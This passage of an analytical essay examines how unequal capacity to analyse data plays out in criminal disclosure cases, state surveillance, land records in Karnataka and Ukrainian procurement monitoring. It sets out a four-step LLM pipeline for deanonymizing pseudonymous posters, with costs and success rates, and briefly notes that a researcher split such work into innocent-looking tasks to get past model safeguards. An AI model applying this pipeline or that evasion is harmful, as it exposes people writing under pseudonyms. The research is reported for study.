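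In his dissent, Judge Darian Pavli compared the demand for specifics to asking someone to give the exact location of a needle in a haystack. He wanted prosecutors in such cases to give the defence searchable files by default, and search capacities comparable to their own. He also noted that even when the defence has good access, the prosecution usually has more time with the evidence, more analysts and closer knowledge of the material.

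The defendants did not show that a search would have helped them. They cited another case from the financial crisis, then still under appeal, in which they said the defence had searched certain e-mails and found that the prosecution was wrong to call a loan unsecured. If they were right, that case is an example of the stronger party missing something, perhaps because it had no reason to look.

### Rook: 14 million files in three and a half months

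The defendants in Iceland could not see most of the data, so their complaint was partly about collection. Seven weeks after the Iceland ruling, different judges of the European Court of Human Rights decided *Rook v. Germany* (2019), in which access was closer to equal. Michael Rook, a manager at a large electronics retailer, was on trial for taking bribes. The police had stored about 45,000 phone calls, 34,000 text messages and other data sets, and 14 million electronic files. They put only 28 call transcripts and about 1,100 of the electronic files into the paper file the prosecution used.

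Rook's lawyer could examine everything else, but he had to listen to the calls at a police station. He had access for four hours each weekday, with an officer present to protect other people's privacy. If the average call lasted three minutes, hearing them all would have taken about 2,250 hours, or over two years of weekdays. He went 22 times. The police ran searches for him using criteria he chose, such as a phone line or a date, and later gave him lists of the results.

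The police had loaded the 14 million files into a forensic program, so the copy that the lawyer received in May 2012 could be read only with that program, which cost €4,031.72. START I required each side to supply the information needed to decode its missile recordings, but here the authorities had taken files that free software could read and made them harder to use. The trial court refused to pay for the program because Rook could afford three lawyers. In September the police supplied a version that worked with free software, and the verdict came in December.

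Rook therefore had 108 days with a readable copy. Looking at each file for one second, day and night, would have taken 162 days. The judges unanimously found the time sufficient because the defence needed an effective opportunity to identify the relevant files, not to read every one. They considered Rook well placed to identify them because he knew what had happened and whom he had spoken to. They also noted that only one of his lawyers had examined the data, and that he never explained how the restrictions had harmed his defence.

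The judges had a point, because background knowledge is part of analytic capacity. A defendant may know which conversation would clear him, while the police have to guess. But he knows much less about what his colleagues wrote to each other when he was not there.

It is unclear whether better software would have changed the result. In 2017 a civil court considered the same allegations and could not establish that Rook had taken bribes, chiefly because it found the main witness less reliable than the criminal court had. Searching the files might not have settled that disagreement.

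### Skilling: several hundred million pages

Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the failed energy company Enron, received far more data. The prosecution gave him an "open file", meaning access to practically everything it had. When he appealed his conviction, he argued that the file was so large that it effectively hid the evidence in his favour. Reading it would have taken "scores of attorneys, working around-the-clock for several years".

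The Fifth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, put the file at several hundred million pages. It rejected the argument in *United States v. Skilling*, largely because the government had done more than hand over the pages. The file was electronic and searchable. Prosecutors had picked out "hot documents" that they thought important to their case or potentially relevant to Skilling's defence, and had indexed these and other documents. They had also given Skilling access to databases from earlier Enron lawsuits. The judges concluded that the government was in no better position than Skilling to find helpful evidence in the file.

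An earlier decision by the trial judge, Lake (2005), in *United States v. Causey*, partly supports this conclusion. The government had not read the whole file either, and had relied mainly on word searches for the electronic part. The defendants complained about 80 million pages but did not claim that they were unable to review the 300,000 pages of hot documents. Reading those at a minute a page would take 5,000 hours, or about six months for a team of five lawyers.

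The Fifth Circuit said that padding a large file with pointless material, or making it unduly hard to access, might still raise serious problems. It also said that prosecutors may not hide evidence in a huge file, knowing that it favours the defence, and hope that nobody finds it.

One piece of evidence that might have helped Skilling was not in the file. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, testified that he had gone through a list of talking points with Skilling, and the prosecution used the list to argue that Skilling knew about secret deals. According to investigators' interview notes, Fastow had said he didn't think he had discussed a "list" with Skilling, though it is unclear which list he meant. The summary that the defence received left this out. The government released the complete notes only during Skilling's appeal, so his search tools could not have found the remark earlier.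 The appeal judges called the omission troubling but could not rule on it because the trial judge had never seen that page of the notes.

### Search, time, signposts and good faith

The judges in these cases looked at similar things, though they did not set them out as a common test.

| Question | *Einarsson* | *Rook* | *Skilling* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the defence search the data? | No, apart from the defendants' own e-mails and calls | Yes, with police help for the calls and a long delay for the files | Yes |
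| Was there enough time? | Not decisive | Yes, because the defence did not have to read everything | Not decisive, given the search tools and indices |
| Did anyone point out key documents? | A list of relevant documents, but none of the folders' contents | Lists of calls and messages | Hot documents and indices |
| Did prosecutors hide anything in the data? | No sign that they knew of helpful evidence | Not an issue | No evidence that they did |

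Searchability matters most, since three months may be plenty of time to review the files with a good search program and far too little without one. Flagged documents save the defence a great deal of reading, but they reflect the interests of whoever flagged them. Even an honest prosecutor is unlikely to flag an e-mail that supports the defendant's explanation if they have never thought of that explanation.

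More access can make the weaker party worse off if it also transfers the work of searching. In *Skilling*, opening the file meant that the government did not have to point out favourable documents. Jonathan Fisher, a barrister who reviewed disclosure rules for the British government, similarly proposed that in cases with one defendant, prosecutors could hand back material the defendant had once held and then no longer have to search it for evidence in his favour. The government declined to adopt this version because it conflicted with existing law, under which police should extract only the data they need from a device. Although a defendant with good software might have gained from the exchange, one without it could have been left with material that nobody would search.

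### New rules for AI review

In England and Wales, prosecutors must give the defence any material that could reasonably undermine their case or help the defendant. They list most other relevant material, but the defence has no general right to search it. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) announced in July that the government would change the official code to make clear that police and prosecutors may use technology, including AI, to find material for disclosure. They will not have to check every item by hand.

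A claim to have disclosed everything helpful is a claim that something is absent from the rest, and such claims rarely have a short proof. Suppose that 20 documents among four million would help the defendant and that the software has a 95 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

Random checks would not help much. Someone who read 10,000 of the four million documents would have only a one in 400 chance of finding any particular document the software had missed.

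A second search by the defence could do much more, even with a weaker tool. If it caught 80 percent of what the first search missed, the chance that at least one helpful document stayed hidden would fall to

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.2)²⁰ = 18 percent

This assumes the two searches make different mistakes. If both sides used the same model with similar instructions, the second search might add very little. Human reviewers miss documents too, so these figures support running a second search but aren't a reason to avoid AI.

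British ministers have been cautious about giving the defence such a search. Fisher recommended that, in the most complex cases, a judge should decide how the defence gets information about, and "possibly access to", the prosecution's software. The Home Office committed only to exploring a pilot of the court procedure that would include this. Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts, recommended that the defence be able to propose search terms and see the results. The government accepted the principle but said the details, including how this would work with AI tools, needed more thought.

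Letting the police run the defence's searches protects the privacy of everyone else in the data, but the prosecution then learns what the defence is looking for. Defence lawyers could avoid this by searching on the prosecution's system themselves, provided investigators could not see their queries.

Fisher decided against giving the defence the "keys to the warehouse", meaning all the unused material. He told Red Lion Chambers, in *Disclosure in a Digital Age*, that several teams would have to review the same files at great public expense, and that few solicitors on legal aid have the resources to do so. This lack of resources is also an argument for giving the defence tools along with the files.

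In *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, Eddison-Cook (2026), a lawyer at a firm that does defence work, warns that the gap between prosecution and defence may widen. Eddison-Cook expects prosecutors to adopt new systems quickly while small firms struggle to work out what went wrong with them. To challenge a disclosure decision, a lawyer may need to know how the software works and what instructions a model received. The government has resisted a proposal that an officer certify in each case that the software was working properly, and prefers to refer to organisation-wide checks. Eddison-Cook also discusses the alternative of a joint expert who would explain to the court how the prosecution had used its tools. This would cost less than hiring an expert for each side, but might still be too expensive for routine cases.

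### What a cheap model could do for the defence

There is little direct evidence yet on whether cheap AI models are narrowing the gap in criminal cases, but the cost of reading the files is no longer the main obstacle. The cheap open-weight model from the earlier newspaper example could read all four million documents in an average fraud case for about $840 if each is 1,500 tokens long, or $1,680 if it also wrote a short note on each. Both figures are well below the price of the program Rook's lawyer refused to buy. The firm could also run the model itself and keep the files confidential.

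The lawyers' time costs far more. If the model flagged 1 percent of the documents, someone would have to read 40,000 documents. At two minutes each, this would take over 1,300 hours, or about 190 seven-hour days. A better model, or a lawyer who knew what to ask, could shorten the list considerably. The defence also has an easier task than the prosecution in one respect, because it doesn't have to prove that nothing remains in the files. A single e-mail may create reasonable doubt, and once somebody has found it, the judge and jury can read it for themselves.

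Legal aid in England and Wales already pays for some disclosure work before a suspect is charged, but few lawyers claim it. The Home Office says the Ministry of Justice will consider how to encourage more lawyers to claim it. Meanwhile, police forces are due to receive £115 million over three years for AI and automation.

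## Citizens and the state: personal data and public records

A defendant knows that the police are searching his files and can ask a judge for better access, but people whose posts and phone records a government analyses usually don't know about it. Brin and Schneier argued mostly about this relationship between citizens and the state. Citizens can also analyse what the state publishes about itself.

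### From scattered posts to a name

Millions of people write online under pseudonyms. Anyone can read their posts, so in principle anyone can work out who they are. Suppose a forum user in a country of 300 million people mentions her city, where one person in 300 lives. A year later she mentions her profession, which one person in 1,000 has, and later still her university, which one in 500 attended. If these facts are independent of one another, the number of people who fit all three is

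300,000,000 / (300 × 1,000 × 500) = 2

A remark about her age would probably be enough to choose between the two. Until recently, her main protection was that hardly anyone would read ten years of posts to find three useful sentences.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that language models could do that reading. They gave models comments by real users of the discussion site Reddit and asked for attributes such as the users' location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one example, a user complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. The model infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Removing obvious identifiers from the text did not prevent such guesses.

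A city and an income are still not a name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the rest of the work in four steps:

1. A language model reads someone's posts and summarises anything that might identify the writer, such as jobs, places and hobbies.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists, and picks the closest candidates from a large set of profiles.
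3. A stronger model compares the candidates in detail and either picks one or declines to answer.
4. The model rates its own confidence, and the attacker ignores every match below a chosen threshold.

To avoid exposing anyone, the researchers tested this on people whose identity was already public. They used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then had the software look for each person among about 89,000 accounts.

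The results depend on how confident the attacker must be before giving an answer. Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of people in the test whom the attacker correctly identifies. Raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
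| Similarity of summaries alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With a model reasoning briefly | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With a model reasoning at length | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 percent precision, the older method identified about one person out of 987, and the best method about 445. Both started from the same profiles, so the comparison shows the analytic gap unusually clearly. It somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the older method came from an attack on film ratings and was not designed for prose, and a patient human investigator would have identified far more people than it did.

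Longer reasoning made no real difference at 90 percent precision, but it raised recall by nine percentage points at 99 percent precision. An advertiser can tolerate one wrong match in ten, so the extra computing helps it little. It helps more when someone is planning an arrest and wants to avoid arresting the wrong person.

The researchers also tried AI agents that could search the open web. Given disguised profiles of 338 Hacker News users, the agents named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to name nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On the anonymised interviews with scientists that Li had attacked, an agent identified nine of 33 people, as far as the researchers could judge by hand. Lermen and colleagues did not have to split the job into innocent-looking tasks to get past the models' safeguards, as Li had done.

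These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links to a LinkedIn profile is unlikely to have been hiding, and may have left many more clues than a dissident would. People who write more are also much easier to identify. In a test on Reddit film discussions, the researchers split each user's posts between two profiles and had the software match them. At 90 percent precision, it matched 3 percent of users whose two profiles had one film in common, but 48 percent of those with ten or more.

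Almost anyone can afford to try unmasking a few anonymous accounts. A stalker may need only $4 to identify one person, while a ministry would pay $1 million to $4 million to unmask a million critics. Citizens could use the same method on a police officer's anonymous account. For public posts, the state's advantage therefore comes less from its models than from the other records it can compare the posts with and what it can do once it has a name.

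### Records that anyone can buy

Many phone apps collect their users' locations and share them, along with a number that identifies the phone to advertisers. Data brokers combine these records and sell them to marketers, investors and governments. The records usually contain no names, but a phone that is at one address at night and another during the day is easy to connect to a person. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which knowing where someone was at four points in time was enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

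In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which was buying phone location data, told Congress in 2021 that it did not think this ruling covered data for sale on the open market. It had let its staff search the American part of the data five times in two and a half years. In a 2022 report, since declassified, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence wrote that commercial data now covered nearly everyone and was as sensitive as information that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person.

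Five searches in two and a half years is far from mass surveillance, but public documents show much more about what data agencies buy than about how they analyse it. In one of the clearer reports of AI use, Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned AI-assisted reviews of public posts on the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, to look for apparent supporters of Hamas. Much less is public about whether agencies use language models on purchased location data, or what they have found that way.

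The state's critics can use this market too. In 2024, journalists from netzpolitik.org, Bayerischer Rundfunk and Wired used a broker's free sample of 3.6 billion phone locations in Germany to follow phones in and out of American military bases. This is close to what Brin hoped for, since people outside government used the same data to watch the state. But a government can also combine purchased records with tax, immigration and police files that journalists can't see. That part of its advantage comes from having data that others lack, not from better analysis.

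### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, Nazzaro (2026) reports that a dispute that year between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense centred on how far the department could use the company's AI to conduct surveillance and compile information about American citizens and residents.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position on February 26 in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but he wanted to keep mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons out of the contracts. Common Dreams quotes his view that AI-driven mass surveillance poses "serious, novel risks to our fundamental liberties".

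The department objected to a supplier setting such limits. In a post quoted in Free Press Journal's *Liar has God complex US War Department slams Anthropic CEO after refusal*, it gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27, after which it would end the partnership and label the company a supply chain risk. According to Amodei, the department would sign contracts only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models.

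The department also said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the two sides may have defined "surveillance" differently. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the latest contract offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

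Both sides may have been sincere. If an agency may lawfully buy a phone's location data and read its owner's public posts, then it may arguably also use a model to combine the two for millions of people. An official might not consider this surveillance, because nobody has collected anything new. Geer's demonstration with the embarrassing questions shows why the people whose data is combined might disagree.

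The department did apply the label, and two courts have since disagreed about it. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called it "unlawful retaliation" in August. She found that the government had not shown that Anthropic threatened national security, according to TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism*. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was weighing its options. The Washington court does not hear appeals from California, so it was not reviewing Lin's decision. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds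 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the result as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon, which can keep the company out of military contracts.

Both cases were about the label, so they don't settle whether the department may use AI to build profiles of Americans from data it has bought. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can withhold analytic capacity from a government, but probably not for long. The department can turn to a supplier that accepts its terms, or run an open-weight model on its own machines and be a few months behind the best models. A legal limit would bind every supplier and agency.

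### Three million false alarms

There is a good argument that mass surveillance is less useful to a state than people fear. Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are planning serious violence, and that software classifies 99 percent of people correctly, whether or not they are dangerous. It flags 2,970 of the 3,000 real threats. It also flags 1 percent of everyone else:

0.01 × 299,997,000 = 2,999,970 people

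Only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a real threat. If investigators spent ten hours on each flagged person, they would need 30 million hours, or about 15,000 people working full time for a year. They would still miss the 30 plotters whom the software did not flag.

A somewhat better model would not solve this problem. For even half of the alarms to be right, the error rate among harmless people would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000. Terrorism is also so rare that a model would have few examples to learn from. Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper, a policy analyst, made this argument in 2006 against American plans to find terrorists through data mining. They thought investigators should follow leads from known suspects instead.

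Their alternative also shows that the argument no longer protects people when an agency starts with one known person. To learn whom a journalist meets, an agency can look up her phone in purchased data and list every phone that spent more than 20 minutes beside it, without classifying 300 million people. If there are 60, an analyst can check each by hand, and a 1 percent error rate would produce less than one mistake on average.

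The argument is also weak when the state is looking for something common. Suppose a government wants a list of opposition supporters, who make up 30 million of the 300 million. The same software would correctly flag 29.7 million of them and wrongly flag 2.7 million others, so about 92 percent of the names on the list would be right. False alarms are therefore only a minor obstacle to political profiling, although they seriously hinder the search for a few unknown plotters.

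Further tests can also help with rare threats. If a second test were also 99 percent accurate and made independent mistakes, it would cut the 3 million false alarms to about 30,000, and a third would cut them to 300. Over 2,900 real threats would remain. But if one model flags a crime novelist because of her searches about poison, the next model probably will too.

Lermen and colleagues face a similar problem, since most of the accounts an attacker examines may have no match in his files. They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find at least 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the software would identify nine of them correctly and make one false match.

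That estimate is hard to rely on because the researchers had only about 5,000 accounts without a match to test it on, far too few to show an error rate near one in a million. A single wrong answer among those would correspond to 200 in a million, so the estimate must come from a setting at which the software happened to make no errors. The method may work that well, but a government that used it on a whole population could also end up with many wrong names.

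A government agency may not mind mistakes in its analysis as much as a hedge fund, which loses money when it is wrong, because most of the harm falls on the person who misses a flight or loses a visa. Surveillance that is too inaccurate to catch plotters reliably can still frighten people into silence.

A state would meet the test for one-sided surveillance if it regularly identified pseudonymous critics from their public posts while those critics could not learn anything comparable about its officials. The experiments show that the tools exist and are cheap. The public record does not show how often democratic governments use them this way, and people under surveillance might never find out, just as a government might not know that a rival had decrypted its recorded traffic.

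### Land records in Karnataka

The best-known warning about open public records comes from the Indian state of Karnataka. Its Bhoomi ("land") programme replaced registers that 9,000 village accountants had kept by hand. In *Bhoomi*, Chawla, the state's secretary for e-governance, counts 20 million computerised records of land belonging to 6.7 million farmers. Chawla presents the programme as a way to let citizens challenge arbitrary decisions and to reduce local officials' discretion.

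Solomon Benjamin and co-authors studied the results in 2007 and reached a very different conclusion. Clift (2010), in *Gurstein*, circulated a summary by Michael Gurstein, a researcher on community uses of technology. Gurstein wrote that the main users of the records were companies and people with middle and high incomes, who used them to gain land from the poor. They had surveyors and lawyers look for gaps in titles and mistakes in documents, and found promising targets for bribery. Everyone had the same access, but few had the money and professional help to profit from it. Slee (2012), in *Seeing Like a Geek*, quotes a 2007 publication that also blames digitisation for more bribes, slower transactions and the capture of "vast quantities of land" by very large players.

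Later fieldwork supports part of this. Drawing on observation and on interviews with officials, residents and activists, Raman's *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency* found that property developers were the dominant users of Bangalore's digital land records. Anyone who knew a plot's survey number could look up who held it and on what terms, and developers were especially interested in plots under dispute. They used this information, along with money, physical force and knowledge of family crises, to press owners to sell. Some owners thought the visibility of their records had weakened their bargaining position.

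The records also contained many errors that people could exploit. In *Computerisation of Land Records in Karnataka*, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India reports 99,186 cases in three sub-districts in which names had turned into meaningless characters, and 53,069 in which the recorded land area was zero. Across seven districts, people filed 289,489 requests for corrections in the first year. The state government replied that it knew of only about ten cases of meaningless characters, and that many other errors came from the old paper registers. The audit does not show who took advantage of the errors.

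None of this measures how much land changed hands because of the database. Raman concedes that developers captured land information before the records were open, and Bangalore's property boom would have put pressure on small owners anyway. There is also evidence of benefits. In a 2002 survey by the Public Affairs Centre, a Bangalore research group, 66 percent of users of the old system said they had paid a bribe, compared with 3 percent of users of Bhoomi's kiosks. Both findings could be right, because getting a copy of a record is much simpler than transferring a plot. *The Ground Reality* (Sukumaran, 2025) reports that 67 percent of the state's yearly updates to land records now happen without manual intervention.

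Open records seem to have helped developers find and pressure vulnerable owners, but the evidence that they caused a large transfer of land from poor to rich is thin.

Better analysis was only a small part of the developers' advantage. Finding weak titles among 20 million records takes special skill, unlike looking up a survey number, but it has become cheap. If the records were available in bulk and averaged 500 tokens each, the cheap open-weight model from the newspaper example could read them all for about $1,400. A farmers' association could afford that and might spot the weak titles before a developer did. It would still have to pay for lawyers and would have no protection against thugs.

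A change in the law also caused some of the harm. LSE's *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore* (2013) summarises research by Raman and Benjamin on how the Bhoomi programme changed what counted as proof. Occupants had relied on many kinds of document, including agreements on stamped paper witnessed by village council members. After Bhoomi, courts accepted only the digital record as legal title, and many older papers became inadmissible. The programme's chief architect credited its success to reducing more than 1,500 types of land tenure to 256. Large developers, who wanted clear titles to big tracts of land, had lobbied for digitisation.

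Slee appears to mix two of Raman's cases in saying that Dalits in Tamil Nadu lost a land claim because courts accepted only digital records. That rule comes from the Karnataka case. The Dalits in Tamil Nadu were still fighting for their three acres when Raman wrote, and their difficulty was obtaining records. They had repeatedly asked the Forest Department for its old survey maps under India's right-to-information law, but had received only evasive replies. Their leader was also attacked in 2006, allegedly by the man who occupied the land. Better software would not have helped them collect the records or given them the capacity to act.

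### Public contracts in Ukraine

Ukraine's procurement system lets citizens read records about the state, whereas Bhoomi mostly let citizens, including developers, read records about other citizens. Since 2016, Ukrainian public bodies have had to run most of their larger purchases through ProZorro, an online platform that publishes the tender, the bids, the winner and the contract. Its slogan is "everyone sees everything", and companies, auditors, journalists and the officials who do the buying can all see the same records.

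A single record rarely reveals much. Suppose that a town buys road repairs in 20 auctions, and the same two firms bid in every one. In each auction there are two bids and the lower one wins, so each looks like normal competition. But if firm A wins all 20, something is probably wrong. If the firms were evenly matched and bid independently, the chance that A would win every time would be

0.5²⁰, or about one in a million

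This doesn't prove collusion, because A may be the cheaper firm. An investigator would next check whether the two firms share an address, an owner or an accountant. As in Andrejevic's example of job applicants and their browsers, the pattern appears only across many records, but here outsiders have all the records and can do the sorting themselves.

Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group, set up DOZORRO in 2016 as a platform where anyone can comment on a tender. A network of civic groups investigates suspicious tenders and sends complaints to the buyers, auditors or police. In 2018 the group added a machine-learning tool. Experts had rated about 3,500 tenders for signs of corruption, and the software learned from their ratings which other tenders deserved a closer look. This approach is harder for dishonest officials to evade than a fixed list of warning signs, because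 nobody has written down the patterns the software uses.

False alarms are much less of a problem here than in the search for terrorists. Suspicious tenders are far more common than terrorists, and a volunteer can often check one in an hour by reading the documents. A mistaken flag also does less harm, because an innocent official faces some embarrassment and has to write a letter of explanation rather than spend a night in jail.

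DOZORRO can't cancel a contract, though. Bidders can appeal to Ukraine's competition authority, which can overturn a buyer's decision, but a civic group that wasn't bidding generally can't appeal. It can report signs of a violation to the State Audit Service, and the law recognises such reports as grounds for an official review. The auditors then decide what to do, so a group could correctly identify many rigged tenders and see no change in most of them.

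The system also depends on the state continuing to publish. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine relaxed its procurement rules and kept military contracts out of public view. In January 2023 the journalist Yurii Nikolov reported that the defence ministry was paying 17 hryvnias for eggs that cost about 7 in Kyiv's shops. A deputy minister resigned within days. Nikolov needed only basic arithmetic to compare the prices, but he got the ministry's prices from a contract that was not on ProZorro, so no analysis of the open data could have uncovered them.

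### What pooling can do

| | Karnataka | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the records are about | Landholders, many of them poor | Public buyers and their suppliers |
| Who made most use of them | Property developers | Civic groups, journalists, bidders and auditors |
| What the analysis found | Owners, disputes and weak titles | Suspicious tenders |
| Who could act on it | Developers, with money, lawyers and sometimes force | Buyers, auditors, the competition authority and the police |

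DOZORRO is good evidence for Brin's hope that citizens can keep up by pooling their efforts. Most Ukrainians will never study a tender, but they benefit when somebody else does, and the group behind DOZORRO can hire analysts and train software that no individual could afford. It also had favourable conditions, because the state publishes the records in a standard form and other bidders have a financial reason to complain when a tender is rigged.

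Many places lack people who can pool the data. Wright, Prakash and colleagues, in *Report on Open Government Data in India*, found few technologists working on social and political questions there, and thought that civil society groups would have limited ability to use machine-readable data. They wanted the government itself to publish information in a form that ordinary people could use offline. Cheap language models have since made machine-readable data somewhat easier to use.

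The people who take part may also not be the ones who most need help. Slee cites a study of TheyWorkForYou, a British website that tracks what members of parliament say and how they vote. Its users were disproportionately men, older people and university graduates, although one in five had not been politically active in the past year.

Pooling does less for people whom the state is watching. An organisation can show that an agency bought location data, and it can sue, but it can't repeat the agency's analysis without the agency's other files. Nor can it protect a member who posted too many details under a pseudonym ten years ago. If it identified the anonymous account of an abusive police officer, it could publish the name, but only a prosecutor or the police force could take further action. Police who started with the name of one of the group's members could go to that person's home the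 same evening.

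## Which offsets work, and for whom

The six cases differ in who sees the data, how wide the analytic gap is, what has narrowed it, and how much power the parties have to act on what they find. Ukraine's civic groups, for example, can read public contracts as well as anyone but can't cancel one, while a police force can act on a single name.

| Case | Who sees the data | How much more the stronger analyst extracts | Power over the others | What has narrowed the gap |
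|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test monitoring | Treaty signatories, though 34 had no account | Up to 30 candidate events where the bulletin lists one | None so far | Common bulletin, free software, training |
| Open Skies and START | Treaty members | Unmeasured, probably little | No clear example | Matching sensors, labels for missile data |
| Stock markets | Everyone | Extra returns of 2 to 4 percent a year for funds that rely heavily on AI | Money, but no hold over other investors | Cheap models, prices that reveal what traders know |
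| Open-source code and encrypted messages | Everyone for code, whoever taps the line for messages | Thousands of flaws in code, all or nothing for messages | Potentially great: entry to computers and private files | Early access for defenders, new encryption |
| Criminal trials | The prosecution, and the defence in whole or part | Unmeasured | Yes, but mostly from the law | Search tools, lists of key documents, time |
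| Citizens and the state | Everyone for posts and public registers, only the state for police files | In one test, 45 percent of people identified, against 0.1 percent with an older method | Yes, where one side has police, lawyers or thugs | Civic groups with hired analysts |

In most of the six cases, the stronger party also has its own data, such as satellite images or police files, so part of its apparent advantage in analysis comes from unequal data collection.

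### When a better reading becomes power

The capacity to act on the data seems to matter most. Developers in Karnataka looked up a survey number, while volunteers in Ukraine searched thousands of tenders. The developers still gained more leverage over landholders than the volunteers did over officials, because they had money and lawyers and the volunteers had to rely on auditors.

Better tools help the weaker party most when it can benefit from them without outperforming others. They therefore do more for a small state watching for nuclear tests than for a small investor. They do even less for someone under surveillance, such as a dissident who needs the police to learn less about her. She already knows who she is, so software that can identify her from her posts can at most show her which ones to delete.

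A finding that nobody can check may weaken or strengthen the party that makes it, depending on whether that party has to persuade others. The United States needed to persuade other governments that China had tested a weapon, but the signal from Lop Nur was too weak and ambiguous. An official who refuses a visa because software flagged the applicant doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the applicant can't refute the finding because she never sees it.

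It also matters whether the others know what the stronger party has learned. A hedge fund's trades gradually show other investors what it has learned, but people whose stored messages a government decrypts may never find out.

Six cases can't establish a general rule, and the most dangerous one, decrypted traffic, is still partly hypothetical. But the cases suggest that an offset can fail even if it narrows the analytic gap, for example because the stronger party can still act alone or in secret.

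### Five states and one strong analyst

Suppose that five states monitor one another's high-risk laboratories, which handle germs that could start a pandemic. Each state posts the same kinds of records (such as sample inventories, synthetic DNA orders, door logs and air-pressure readings) to a shared pool. Every month, simple software flags 1,000 leads, 200 from each state. State A can investigate 500 leads a month, while B, C, D and E can investigate 50 each.

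One of B's leads points to a real safety breach. If every state chooses at random among the 800 leads about the other four, A's chance of finding the breach that month is 500/800, or about 63 percent. C's chance is 50/800, or about 6 percent. If the breach is at one of A's laboratories instead, the chance that at least one of the other four finds it is

1 − (1 − 50/800)⁴ = 23 percent

This would meet the test for one-sided surveillance. A could also use its findings as leverage, for example by offering to keep quiet about B's breach if B signs a trade agreement.

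### Help for the weaker states

A common analyst would give every state the same findings, as the International Data Centre in Vienna does for nuclear tests. If the five states set up an office as capable as A, it could investigate half of all leads and report to everyone, so a breach at A would have at least a 50 percent chance of being discovered. If they split the cost equally, each weaker state would pay twice what it spends on its own analysts. If A paid most of the cost, it could threaten to withdraw its funding.

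The office would not end A's advantage. Once the office had announced which leads it had covered, A could investigate the 400 remaining leads about other states and so know everything about them. C could investigate only 50 more, which would bring its coverage to about 56 percent. A common analyst therefore works well when states only need to know about breaches, but poorly when A benefits from knowing more than the others. It can also fail slowly if the weaker states close their own teams and nobody is left to notice the office's mistakes.

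Shared tools and training would help the weaker states do the work themselves. If A's software let C investigate 200 leads a month instead of 50, C could cover every lead about A on its own. The main drawback for A is that the others would learn which patterns its software looks for and could keep those patterns out of their records. START's interpretive data largely avoided this problem because it covered how to decode the tapes, not how the other side would analyse them.

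A could instead let C run searches on A's system, much as a defendant has the right to search the prosecution's files, but then A might see what C was looking for. Shared tools also go out of date. If A gives away last year's version every year, the others improve steadily but never catch up.

In this example, B, C, D and E can pool their capacity to investigate 4 × 50 = 200 leads, which is every lead about A. But they would then have no capacity left to watch one another and would have to rely on A for that. A could also break up the group by offering E private briefings. Without E, the others could cover only 150 of the 200 leads, or 75 percent. And if all the members use the same model to judge the leads, they may all dismiss the same one.

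Parties that lack analysts can also contract outside ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR has a contract to help the European Union's AI Office assess the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Such a contract gives the office expertise without years of recruiting, but leaves it dependent on a small number of specialists.

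### Rules for the stronger state

The five could require any state that accuses another to post the records it relied on and each step of its reasoning. Checking an accusation takes less work than finding the evidence for it. If it takes as much work as investigating one lead, C could check 50 accusations a month. The rule would make it hard for A to impose sanctions based on an exaggerated claim, but it would also expose A's methods and slow its response to a real emergency.

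The rule doesn't stop A from staying silent about what it finds, though, and A's threat to B depends on that silence. The states could also require A to report everything it finds, but they would struggle to prove that it had withheld something. As a partial test, each state could plant harmless fake breaches in its own records. If A investigates 63 percent of leads and reports honestly, it should report about 63 of every 100 fakes. If it reports only 25, the other states know that something is wrong, but not which real breaches A is hiding.

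Another possible rule would give those at risk a head start, like the early access Anthropic gave software maintainers. A would have to tell B about a breach 30 days before telling anyone else. B could then repair a faulty door seal before anyone exploited it, but B could also use the time to destroy evidence.

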